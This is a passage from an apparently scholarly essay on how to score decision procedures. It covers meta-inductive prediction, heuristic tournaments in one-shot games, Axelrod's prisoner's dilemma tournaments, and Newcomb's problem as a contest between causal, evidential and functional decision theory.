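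The argument does not require a stable environment. Schurz and Thorn call the property access-optimality, because in the long run the agent does at least as well as the best method it has access to. If all of its methods are poor, it may do poorly too. Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, raises the further worry that Schurz's argument needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods. For instance, if new methods arrived as fast as new rounds, k/n would not shrink, and neither would the bound.

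A method with the long-run guarantee might still predict less accurately in the short run. Thorn and Schurz tested this on the twenty data sets that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used to test take-the-best. They put the pairs of objects in random order, had the methods learn as they went, and repeated this 1,000 times for each data set. Take-the-best usually did slightly better than attractivity weighting, but its lead ever exceeded 0.01 in only four of the data sets. The two methods made the same prediction 98 per cent of the time. Take-the-best looked up 2.3 cues per pair, and attractivity weighting looked up 2.5.

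Multiple regression was generally the best weighting method, although it had trailed take-the-best in the original test of prediction. The new test probably favoured regression because each object appeared in many pairs, so most later pairs contained objects it had already learned from. When Thorn and Schurz gave attractivity weighting access to regression and two other ways of combining cues, it soon did almost as well as the best of them.

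The validities of the cues did not drift during these games, so the results show only that the guarantee involves little loss in stable environments. Schurz's other simulations included methods whose success rates constantly rose and fell. In those simulations, always copying the method with the best record did worse than the best method itself. Some other methods, such as weighting every method by its validity, beat attractivity weighting in some changing environments but do worse in others. Schurz and Thorn recommend adding any such method to the toolbox and still using attractivity weighting to choose from it.

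### Methods that do not always apply

Comparing records is harder when some methods give no answer in some rounds, as a cue does when two cities share a feature. Schurz and Hertwig propose a measure for this:

cognitive success = validity × applicability

Applicability is the share of the intended predictions that a method actually makes, and validity is its average score on those.

They illustrate the measure with four systems for reasoning from generalisations that have exceptions. Schurz and Thorn had tested these systems in randomly generated environments. The table adds an example of what each system concludes from the premises that 95 per cent of birds fly and 95 per cent have wings. The score measures how much better a system does than guessing.

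| System | Typical conclusion | Applicability | Validity | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Birds that are male or not male fly | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| P | Birds with wings fly | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | Male birds fly | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | Things that do not fly are not birds | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

System O is the most accurate but rarely yields a useful conclusion. QC treats the generalisations as if they had no exceptions, so it yields many conclusions and is often wrong. Z assumes that a bird's sex makes no difference unless there is evidence that it does, and it has the highest cognitive success. The order stayed the same under three other scoring rules.

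The ranking can still depend on how we score missing predictions. Suppose one method averages 0.9 on 40 per cent of cases and makes no prediction on the rest, while another averages 0.6 on all of them. Multiplying each average by the share of cases predicted gives 0.36 and 0.60, so the second method ranks higher. Thorn and Schurz instead treat a missing prediction as a prediction of 0.5, which scores 0.5 when the answer is yes or no. The first method then scores 0.66 and ranks higher.

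Schurz and Hertwig seem to have used the more generous scoring when they applied meta-induction to a football tipping competition with 1,071 participants and 1,514 Australian matches. The best participant averaged 0.640 on the 39 per cent of matches they tipped. Schurz and Hertwig report an overall figure of 0.554, which is about what counting each skipped match as 0.5 would give. Multiplying the average by the share of matches tipped would give only 0.25.

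Weighting the participants by past success scored 0.579 over all the matches, and copying whoever had the best record among those who tipped a match scored 0.577. Both forms of meta-induction beat every participant overall. The best participants were more accurate on the matches they chose to tip, but meta-induction scored higher overall because it always had someone to follow. There is no sign that it predicted any given match better than they did.

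Schurz and Hertwig measure accuracy rather than money or survival because they think accurate prediction serves nearly every goal. To choose well, a person has to predict which act will have the best results. They allow an exception for placebos, where a false belief in a pill can help the patient and learning the truth would spoil the effect, but they consider such cases rare.

### Methods that fail once someone follows them

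The success of a prediction method can depend on whether anyone relies on it, just as the result in a placebo case depends on what the patient believes. Schurz calls a method a deceiver if it predicts well until someone follows it and badly afterwards. Thorn and Schurz imagine ten methods that are highly accurate except when an agent copies them. An agent that always copies the same one is nearly always wrong, while the other nine methods are nearly always right.

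An example with two deceivers shows how this happens. Suppose the true value is 1 in every round, so each prediction equals its score. Whichever of methods A and B the agent relies on more predicts 0, and the other predicts 1. If the agent relies on them equally, A predicts 0. One agent copies the method with the better record, choosing A in a tie. Another agent uses attractivity weighting. A and B happen to make the same sequence of predictions for both agents.

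| Round | A | B | Copier follows | Copier's score | Weights on A and B | Weighter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | none yet | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
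| 8 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.30 |

A and B each average 0.5, and the copier never scores. The weighter averages about 0.32 over these eight rounds, 0.45 over 100 and 0.495 over 10,000. A deceiver can hurt the weighter only by predicting badly while its weight is large, but this damages its record and reduces its weight. The copier has no such protection because it relies entirely on one method in each round.

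Deceivers need not intend to deceive. Thorn and Schurz mention people who gather fish or berries and all go to whichever place has been most productive. The place becomes crowded, so each of them comes home with little. Drivers choosing a route and firms choosing a market can run into the same problem.

When options cannot be averaged, as when a driver chooses between two roads, Thorn and Schurz treat the weights as probabilities. In the example above, an agent that picks A or B at random in this way will on average score as well as the weighter if the deceivers respond only to the weights. If they could respond to the actual pick, the agent would score 0 in every round. The agent's score therefore depends on what the environment can detect, as it does for learners whose policy the environment reads.

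### The record that occurred

The guarantee compares the agent's score with the scores its methods earned given the choices the agent made. It does not cover what they would have earned if the agent had chosen differently.

Suppose A and B were not deceivers but alternated between right and wrong, whatever anyone did. The first eight rounds would look the same, so an agent could not tell from the record alone which environment it was in. An agent that followed B in odd rounds and A in even ones would always be right in this environment, but the same plan would always fail against the deceivers.

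The omission can lead to much worse results. For example, an angler might decide each morning whether to fish a pond lightly or heavily. The pond is full after a day of light fishing and depleted after a day of heavy fishing. Her catch, on a scale from 0 to 1, is as follows.

| Pond that morning | Light fishing | Heavy fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Depleted | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Heavy fishing would bring in 0.2 more on any morning, so it has the better record whatever she does. From the second day, attractivity weighting makes her fish heavily every time, and her average settles at 0.3. The guarantee holds, because light fishing would have brought in only about 0.1 on those same mornings. But if she had fished lightly every day, the pond would have stayed full and she would have averaged 0.6.

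Ranking the two ways of fishing by V(d) requires running each from the start and comparing their scores, 0.6 and 0.3. With the German cities, this comparison produces the same ranking as the one in the guarantee, because judging one pair of cities does not affect the next. At the pond, the two comparisons produce opposite rankings, even though the pond's condition depends only on how much the angler catches and not on how she decides. Her record of heavy days would not reveal the mistake. She would have to fish lightly for at least one day, accept a catch of 0.1, and check the pond the next morning.

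## Simple rules in games against other players

The angler's catch affected the pond, but nothing in the pond was trying to outwit her. In 2003 the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules do well only in undemanding surroundings like these and would fail against intelligent competitors. He wrote, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) respond in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* with the results of a computer tournament between rules for playing games.

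A game, in the economist's sense, is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other's choice as well as her own. This makes the score V(d) harder to state. A researcher who knew the German cities and a procedure d could work out how well d would do. In a game she also needs to know the opponent's rule, d′. Let q(d′) be the share of opponents who use that rule. The score becomes

V(d, q) = Σₑ P(e) × Σ_d′ q(d′) × U(d, d′, e)

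The inner sum averages a rule's results over all kinds of opponent, weighted by how common each kind is. One could count the opponents as part of e and keep the old formula, but separating them shows that the ranking needs a second set of weights.

### Ten rules and one small game

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) ran the tournament in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*. Their players choose at the same time and meet only once, so neither can learn about the other. In the article's example, one player (call her Anna) picks a row of a table and the other (Ben) picks a column. Each cell shows both players' payoffs.

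| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Anna 58, Ben 57 | Anna 32, Ben 89 | Anna 94, Ben 41 |
| Middle | Anna 34, Ben 46 | Anna 23, Ben 31 | Anna 37, Ben 16 |
| Down | Anna 70, Ben 74 | Anna 41, Ben 12 | Anna 23, Ben 53 |

The tournament compared ten rules, most of which psychologists and economists had already found people using in experiments.

| Rule | How the player chooses | Anna's choice |
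|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability | Any |
| Maxmax | Aims for her own highest payoff | Up |
| Maxmin | Picks the action with the best worst payoff | Up |
| Level-1 | Makes the best reply to an opponent who picks at random | Up |
| Dominance-1 | Does the same, but assumes the opponent avoids dominated actions | Down |
| Level-2 | Makes the best reply to a Level-1 opponent | Down |
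| Level-3 | Makes the best reply to a Level-2 opponent | Down |
| Social maximum | Aims for the highest total payoff | Down |
| Equality | Aims for the most equal payoffs | Up |
| Nash equilibrium | Plays her part in an equilibrium | Down |

If Anna uses Level-1, she averages her own payoffs in each row and ignores Ben's. Up averages 61.3, Middle 31.3 and Down 44.7, so she chooses Up.

If she uses Dominance-1, she first checks whether Ben has a dominated action, one that is worse for him than some other action whatever she does. Right is dominated, because Left always gives him a higher payoff (57 against 41, 46 against 16, and 74 against 53). She crosses out Right and averages her remaining payoffs for each of her own actions. Up now averages 45, Middle 28.5 and Down 55.5, so she chooses Down.

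A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Anna's best reply is Down if Ben chooses Left or Centre, and Up if he chooses Right. Ben's best reply is Centre if Anna chooses Up, and Left otherwise. Only Down and Left are best replies to each other, so Anna chooses Down and gets 70, and Ben chooses Left and gets 74.

Whether Down is better for Anna depends on what Ben does. If he chooses Left, as he would under seven of the ten rules, she gets 70 from Down and 58 from Up. If he picks at random, she averages 44.7 from Down and 61.3 from Up. Suppose Anna meets many opponents, some of whom pick at random while the rest choose Left. Up is the better choice if more than about 42 per cent of them pick at random.

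### Random games with hidden payoffs

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig gave each player between 2 and 20 actions and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. They also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At 0.5 the games were harmonious, because an outcome good for one player tended to be good for the other. At 0 they were neutral, and at −0.5 they were competitive.

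The simulations varied how much the players knew by hiding each payoff with a probability between 0 and 80 per cent, in steps of five points. A player estimated the average, spread and correlation of the payoffs from those she could see, and filled each gap with a random draw based on these estimates. She applied her rule to the completed table, but the true payoffs determined her score. The combinations of settings produced 969 environments. In each environment, every rule played against every rule, including itself, in 25,000 games.

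The equilibrium player considered only equilibria in which both players pick a definite action. If a game had several, he used the one with the highest total payoff, an assumption that favoured him. If it had none, he picked at random. Every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise with exact probabilities, but Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left such equilibria out because finding all the equilibria of a single 20-action game would have taken over eight hours, and because they doubted that people play this way in one-off games.

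They scored the rules in three ways:

- The average score is a rule's mean payoff against the whole field. Level-1 and Dominance-1 choose alike in large games, so as opponents they shared one place.
- The worst-case score is its mean payoff against whichever opponent is worst for it.
- The rank score is its percentile rank, averaged over all possible mixes of opponents.

The table leaves out random choice and equality, which had by far the lowest average scores.

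| Rule | Average, neutral | Average, harmonious | Average, competitive | Worst case, neutral | Worst case, competitive | Rank score, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 21.8 | −21.6 | 81 |
| Level-1 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 22.2 | −23.5 | 76 |
| Level-2 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 12.4 | 7.6 | −39.1 | 65 |
| Level-3 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 12.1 | 8.0 | −2.1 | 61 |
| Social maximum | 20.4 | 44.8 | 3.4 | 7.1 | −9.8 | 59 |
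| Nash equilibrium | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | 6.0 | −8.7 | 54 |
| Maxmin | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 45 |
| Maxmax | 14.2 | 32.2 | 5.4 | 9.2 | −8.6 | 41 |

Level-1 ignores the other player's payoffs, yet its average score was within half a point of the best rule's in neutral and competitive games. Social maximum and equilibrium play did best in harmonious games, and social maximum had the advantage once more than about 40 per cent of the payoffs were missing. In neutral games, equilibrium play came within 5 per cent of the best rule only when each player had two actions.

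Level-1 succeeds partly because it averages payoffs. One bad guess at a hidden payoff barely changes the average of a row but can change or remove an equilibrium. In competitive games with a fifth of the payoffs hidden, less than 20 per cent of the equilibrium player's choices matched those he would have made with full information.

The equilibrium player also scored worse because it had no plan for many games. In competitive games with full information, it had no usable equilibrium in 21 per cent of games with two actions per player and 93 per cent of those with twenty. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig counted only games with a usable equilibrium, equilibrium play shared the lead on average score in all three kinds of game, but still trailed Level-1 and Dominance-1 in the worst case. As with the portfolio optimisers, the contest tested a theory together with one way of applying it.

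Hertwig and colleagues overstate the conflict when they call the results "diametrically opposed" to Sterelny's argument. In competitive games, a Level-2 player anticipates a Level-1 opponent's move and earns 66.1 on average, while the Level-1 player loses 23.5, much as Sterelny feared. But maxmin, which is at least as simple as Level-1, had the best worst-case score in every competitive environment with more than two actions, so simplicity alone does not explain Level-1's losses.

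### A different winner for each opponent

The overall scores average over large differences between opponents. The next table shows what five of the rules earned in neutral games against particular opponents, averaged over all game sizes and amounts of missing information.

| Rule | Against random | Against Level-1 | Against Level-2 | Against social maximum | Against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
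| Level-1 | **24.1** | 24.0 | 23.4 | 37.6 | 26.7 |
| Level-2 | 8.2 | **74.5** | 15.5 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| Level-3 | 8.5 | 16.0 | **74.3** | 23.0 | 17.8 |
| Social maximum | 7.3 | 13.4 | 11.8 | **73.9** | 30.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6.2 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 37.1 | **50.7** |

A different rule wins in each column. Level-1 wins only against random play, but it doesn't do badly in any of them, so it does well when players don't know whom they will face. An online tool accompanying Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's *Strategic uncertainty and incomplete information* (2019) lets readers set the mix of opponents. Level-1 and Dominance-1 stay competitive over a wide range of mixes, whereas equilibrium play does well only when most opponents fit its assumptions.

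Which rule wins depends partly on how the opponents are weighted. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig count Level-1 and Dominance-1 together as one opponent to avoid favouring Level-2, which exploits both, and report similar results without this adjustment. But if all ten opponents count equally, Level-2 overtakes Dominance-1 in neutral games, by 28.4 to 25.9, and in competitive games, by 17.7 to 15.9. In neutral games, Level-2 takes the lead once Level-1 and Dominance-1 players together make up more than about 16 per cent of the population, if the other eight rules are equally common.

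According to Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang found that Level-1's choice was the most common one in 72 per cent of the one-shot laboratory games they examined. If Level-1 is that common, a Level-2 player should often earn more, which complicates the suggestion that people favour Level-1 because it succeeds. Perhaps people stay with Level-1 because it takes less effort, or because they are unsure how others think.

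The population can also change as players copy successful rules. Social maximum and equilibrium play each earn the most against players using the same rule, so Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect that either could take over once enough players adopt it.

The results of repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments depend in the same way on which strategies enter. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both.

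Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 runs of a 176-strategy tournament described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

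In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) found a similar dependence in Axelrod's first tournament. The top eight programs never defected first, and two lower-placed programs largely determined how those eight ranked. When Rapoport and colleagues compared the eight only with one another, tit-for-tat tied for last, although just a few points out of almost 4,800 separated first from last.

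### What the opponents can respond to

The ranking depends on the population, but each comparison within a population is fair. If a tester replaces Anna's Level-1 rule with the equilibrium rule, Ben's choice stays the same, because he bases it on the payoffs he sees and his beliefs about players in general. If Ben uses Level-2, he assumes that everyone uses Level-1. He expects Anna to choose Up, so he chooses Centre. He does this even when she follows the equilibrium rule and chooses Down, and he gets 12 instead of the 74 he would have got from Left.

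Opponents in a repeated game react to each other, but only to moves already made. The rules of the 176-strategy tournament forbade programs from inspecting their opponents. Two programs that made the same moves would therefore face the same responses, even if they selected those moves in different ways.

The worst-case score is an exception, because the tester chooses each rule's opponent after seeing the rule. In competitive games, Level-1 does worst against Level-2, and equilibrium play does worst against Level-1, so their worst-case scores come from games against different opponents.

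The difference matters more when the opponents know the policy. Suppose a courier must take the north road or the south road each day, and exactly one is blocked. The table shows how often she gets through under three policies.

| What blocks the road | Always north | Always south | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, on the north road 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Robbers from a population, 40% of whom watch the north road | 60% | 40% | 50% |
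| Robbers who know her policy | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Floods are part of what economists call nature, and they don't respond to anyone's plans. The policies score the same against robbers drawn from a population as they do against floods for now, but if many couriers started going north, more robbers would watch that road, and going south could become better. As with shoppers and advertising, one courier has almost no effect on where the robbers go, so she can still compare the three policies fairly.

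If a traveller always takes the same road, robbers who know her policy wait there. If she tosses a coin, they can't know how it will land, so she gets through half the time. No fixed pattern of blocked roads could produce these results. If one road were open each day under such a pattern, the success rates of always going north and always going south would add up to 100 per cent, but here they add up to zero. A predictor in Newcomb's problem that works out the agent's decision theory resembles these robbers.

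## Newcomb's problem scored as a contest between decision theories

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor instead of the courier's robbers and a choice of boxes instead of roads.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows how the predictor works but not what it forecast.

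Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time. An agent following EDT treats each act as evidence about the forecast:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

She therefore one-boxes, and she would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

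An agent following CDT reasons that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and that nothing she does now can change this. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so she two-boxes.

### Running the contest

In the contests over German cities, every method judged the same list of pairs. The nearest equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a fixed list of boxes. Suppose a tester fills 50 of 100 opaque boxes and sends each agent through the same hundred rounds. The EDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent averages $501,000. CDT wins every contest of this kind by $1,000 a round, however many boxes the tester fills.

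But these boxes no longer reflect a prediction. If a full box counts as a forecast of one-boxing, the forecasts are wrong in half the rounds for each agent. The EDT agent falsely believed that she faced a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy.

The tester could instead keep the same predictor and let it fill the boxes anew for each agent. The EDT agent then averages $990,000 and the CDT agent $11,000. Both tests can be said to keep the environment the same, the first by fixing the contents of the boxes and the second by fixing the predictor's method. This choice didn't arise with the German cities, because a city's population doesn't depend on who is judging it.

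A fixed list makes more sense in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Cancer kills 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it. If half the population has the lesion, half will die of cancer whether or not they smoke. People who always smoke then average $501,000, and people who never smoke average $500,000.

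CDT recommends smoking. On a simple reading, EDT recommends refraining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Some evidentialists reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this kind of defence can also lead EDT to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

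### Varying the act or the theory

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares studying decision theories to testing medicines. A pharmacist varies the treatment, keeps other influences constant, and sees what happens to the disease. Greene argues that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem largely because they vary different things.

He illustrates this with a version by James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT. On Monday, a rich psychologist offers you $1,000. He tells you that he predicted your answer the previous Friday and put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse.

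If the experimenter varies the act, Friday's deposit is the same whether you accept or refuse, so accepting makes you $1,000 richer. If he instead varies the decision theory and lets the psychologist make an accurate prediction about each kind of agent, agents whose theory recommends refusing tend to have $1 million, while agents whose theory recommends accepting tend to have only $1,000. Both experiments are causal, so Greene thinks someone interested in the effects of theories rather than acts can recommend one-boxing and still think about decisions in causal terms.

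EDT calls for a different experiment, in which the experimenter lets the prediction vary and records the average return after each act. This measures the correlation between act and return, which is what an evidentialist wants to know.

EDT does not succeed in every problem with a predictor. In the transparent version, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. Her choice is no longer evidence about the money, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The next table gives the average result of each pattern of choices, assuming the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about every kind of agent.

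| Pattern of choices | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: two-box, two-box, smoke | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| EDT: one-box, two-box, refrain | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 |
| One-box, one-box, smoke | $990,000 | $990,000 | $501,000 |

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it is meant to produce results like those in the bottom row. He argues that in the lesion case, neither smoking nor the theory a person follows affects who gets the lesion, so people who refrain only miss the pleasure of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory so that an agent following it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion case. The agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, on the grounds that an accurate predictor's forecast depends on that output and a lesion does not.

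Greene makes clear that he deduced his results rather than measured them. If a predictor is accurate, it follows that most one-boxers will find the million. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, likewise sees no need to test whether one-boxers end up richer, although he defends two-boxing. In the heuristics contests, by contrast, nobody could have deduced from the definition of regression that it would lose nine percentage points on new cases. One-boxers and two-boxers already know who gets rich in Newcomb's problem, so Greene's results give neither side a new reason to change its mind.

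Greene's main precedent did involve measurement. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to say "heads" or "tails", with a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. Game theory offered no reason to prefer either answer, and two people who choose at random match half the time. But most people say "heads", so they match more often. If four in five do, two strangers match 68 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule was rational whether or not anybody could derive it from axioms.

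### Conditions for a fair test

Greene sets three conditions for an ideal test of a decision theory. The first is that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Nozick originally specified only that the person has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine who gets rich, so the tester has to imagine a situation in which the person's probabilities match the real chances. Greene compares testing a theory on agents with false beliefs to testing a flu treatment on people who wrongly think they have the flu.

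The second condition is unlimited processing, so that no theory loses because the agent ran out of time or made a mistake in arithmetic.

The third is that the rewards must not depend directly on which theory the agent follows. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, their deaths are not evidence of how good CDT is for making decisions. According to Greene, Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards people for an expected act, not for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction, saying that the predictor doesn't care how or why someone one-boxes.

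A contest between CDT and EDT alone could not show whether this condition holds. Suppose one machine fills the box for anyone who follows EDT, and another fills it for anyone it predicts will one-box. Both machines would pay EDT agents the million and leave CDT agents with the thousand. To tell the machines apart, a tester would need an agent who one-boxes for a reason other than following EDT.

When the tester drops the assumption of unlimited processing, the test becomes much more like the heuristics contests. Greene describes a non-idealised test as a set of decision problems, an agent with particular mental abilities, and a time limit. The better theory is the one with the higher weighted average of successes, which is the same idea as the score V(d). Such a test has to vary the theory the agent uses, because an act has the same results however she arrived at it, and those results don't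 reflect the time she spent calculating or the errors she made along the way.

Greene also says that a test of acts should begin when the agent can act, and a test of theories when she can adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, the theory she adopts cannot have affected it. If we credited her theory with the million, we would be testing whatever process produced her rather than the theory.

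### Switching a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, quantifies this dependence on the forecast. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, for instance through education. The score of theory d, written E(U(d)), is the expected utility of a randomly chosen member if everyone switched to d.

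Let x be the sum in the transparent box and z the sum that may be in the opaque one. After everyone switches to theory d, let T(d) be the share of people who two-box and F(d) the share whom the predictor expects to two-box. Everyone who two-boxes gets x, and everyone whom the predictor expects to one-box gets z, so

E(U(d)) = x × T(d) + z × (1 − F(d))

If everyone follows CDT, everyone two-boxes, and the score is x + z × (1 − F(CDT)). If everyone follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough to make EDT recommend one-boxing, the score is z × (1 − F(EDT)). Let Δ be F(CDT) − F(EDT), which is how much the choice of theory changes the predictions. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

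CDT's lead = x − z × Δ

CDT therefore beats EDT when Δ is smaller than x/z. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so EDT wins if choosing CDT instead would make the predictor expect two-boxing from more than one extra person in every thousand.

The size of the lead depends only on Δ, but the scores also depend on how many people the predictor expects to two-box. The table uses shares centred on one half.

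| Δ | Expected to two-box under EDT | Expected to two-box under CDT | EDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | 49.95% | 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |

The first row has the same scores as the contest with a fixed list of boxes. The last row resembles the contest in which the predictor refilled the boxes for each agent.

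Sjölander also proves that CDT never scores below EDT if the relevant beliefs are accurate and a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. In his model, both theories consider average returns in the population, so each theory leads all its followers to the same act. CDT picks the act with the better average effect, and EDT can at best match it. The proof doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, because a person's theory may also affect the prediction. The score V(d) has the same limitation.

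A rule of sometimes one-boxing and sometimes two-boxing can score higher than both theories on this measure. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty only for agents who are more likely than not to two-box. An agent who two-boxed with 49 per cent probability would always find the million and would average $1,000,490.

### Accurate beliefs after the switch

Sjölander assumes that EDT agents have accurate beliefs about the average return to each act. Whether these beliefs are still accurate after the switch depends on how the predictor works.

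Suppose half a population follows EDT and half follows CDT, and the predictor bases its predictions only on what people studied at university. It predicts 95 per cent of each group correctly, because people who follow the same theory mostly studied the same subject. One-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000, and everyone knows these figures.

Now an evening course converts the whole population to EDT. Nobody's university subject changes, so Δ is 0. Everyone one-boxes because of the known averages, but the predictor still expects half of them to two-box, and that half find an empty box. One-boxing now returns $500,000 on average. People had expected $950,000, which was the average in the old population.

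Suppose a few people take both boxes by mistake, and their mistakes are unrelated to what they studied. They average $501,000, which is $1,000 more than everyone else. An EDT agent who knew this would two-box. If almost everyone did so, the remaining one-boxers would still average $1,000 less, so EDT would keep recommending two-boxing and would tie with CDT at $501,000.

CDT therefore wins at Δ = 0 only if EDT agents act on beliefs that the switch has made false. CDT agents act on the belief that taking the second box adds $1,000, which is true both before and after the switch. Under Greene's first condition, a test is unfair if it leaves one side with false beliefs. The test may still be useful to a policy-maker, who has to allow for people relying on outdated figures.

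Sjölander's assumption formally holds in this example, because he defines accuracy by the population as it is, not as it would be after the switch. He notices a "touch of circularity" in the assumption, since the average return to an act depends on who performs it, and who performs it depends on what people believe. He answers that the beliefs come first and that the facts may turn out to match them, but with this predictor the facts don't match.

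In the table's last row, where Δ is 0.9, the belief about one-boxing remains true: EDT agents expect an average of $950,000 and get it. The belief about two-boxing is harder to check because nobody two-boxes, but it would also remain true if the predictor could foresee the occasional person who took both boxes by mistake.

### Two predictors with the same record

A second predictor might work out how people reason about the boxes and also be right about 95 per cent of each group. It would have the same record in the original population as the predictor that goes by university subject, but the two would respond differently to the evening course.

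| What the predictor uses | Average of those who already follow EDT | Average of those who already follow CDT | Score if all follow EDT | Score if all follow CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University subject | $950,000 | $51,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| How people reason | $950,000 | $51,000 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

(The scores for the first predictor use Sjölander's assumption, so the EDT agents still rely on the old averages.)

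We cannot tell from the winnings of actual one-boxers and two-boxers which row we are in. To score the theories, the tester has to know what the predictor would have forecast if the same people had followed a different theory. This is a causal claim about how the environment responds to a procedure, and the city contests could be scored without one.

A tester could find Δ by randomly assigning people to a course in one theory or the other before the predictor studies them. With computer programs, she could swap one decision procedure for another and rerun the predictor.

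But she would still have to defend her choice of score. An evidentialist could propose scoring each theory by how well its present followers do, which would rank EDT first in both rows. A causalist would object that in the first row those followers are rich because of what they studied, and that converting someone to EDT would not make that person rich. The evidentialist could answer that a chooser should consider such correlations. This would repeat their disagreement about Newcomb's problem, except that they would be choosing between theories instead of boxes. Sjölander's score fits the causalist's view, although it still ranks EDT first when the predictor responds strongly enough to people's reasoning.

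### The reply from different opportunities

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. The standard reply, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave in 1978 and David Lewis and Joyce both endorsed, is that the predictor gave the two agents different opportunities. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says on behalf of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." The two-boxer's opaque box was empty, so the $1,000 she took was the most she could get. The one-boxer's box was full, and taking both boxes would have added $1,000 to the million.

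Wells supports the reply with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who one-boxes every month gets rich, while a green-eyed man who two-boxes every month doesn't. The blue-eyed man is richer because of his eyes, and he would have been even richer if he had taken both boxes. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is no different if the predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

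The comparison is convincing for a predictor that relies on university subject, because teaching someone EDT changes neither her degree nor the colour of her eyes. It is less convincing for a predictor that responds to how people reason, because a person who learned EDT before the forecast would probably find a full box, and her theory would have helped create that opportunity. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) avoids comparing people who start with different advantages by imagining the same agent in the same environment and changing only the theory she follows. If she then gets richer, the difference can't be due to her being a luckier person.

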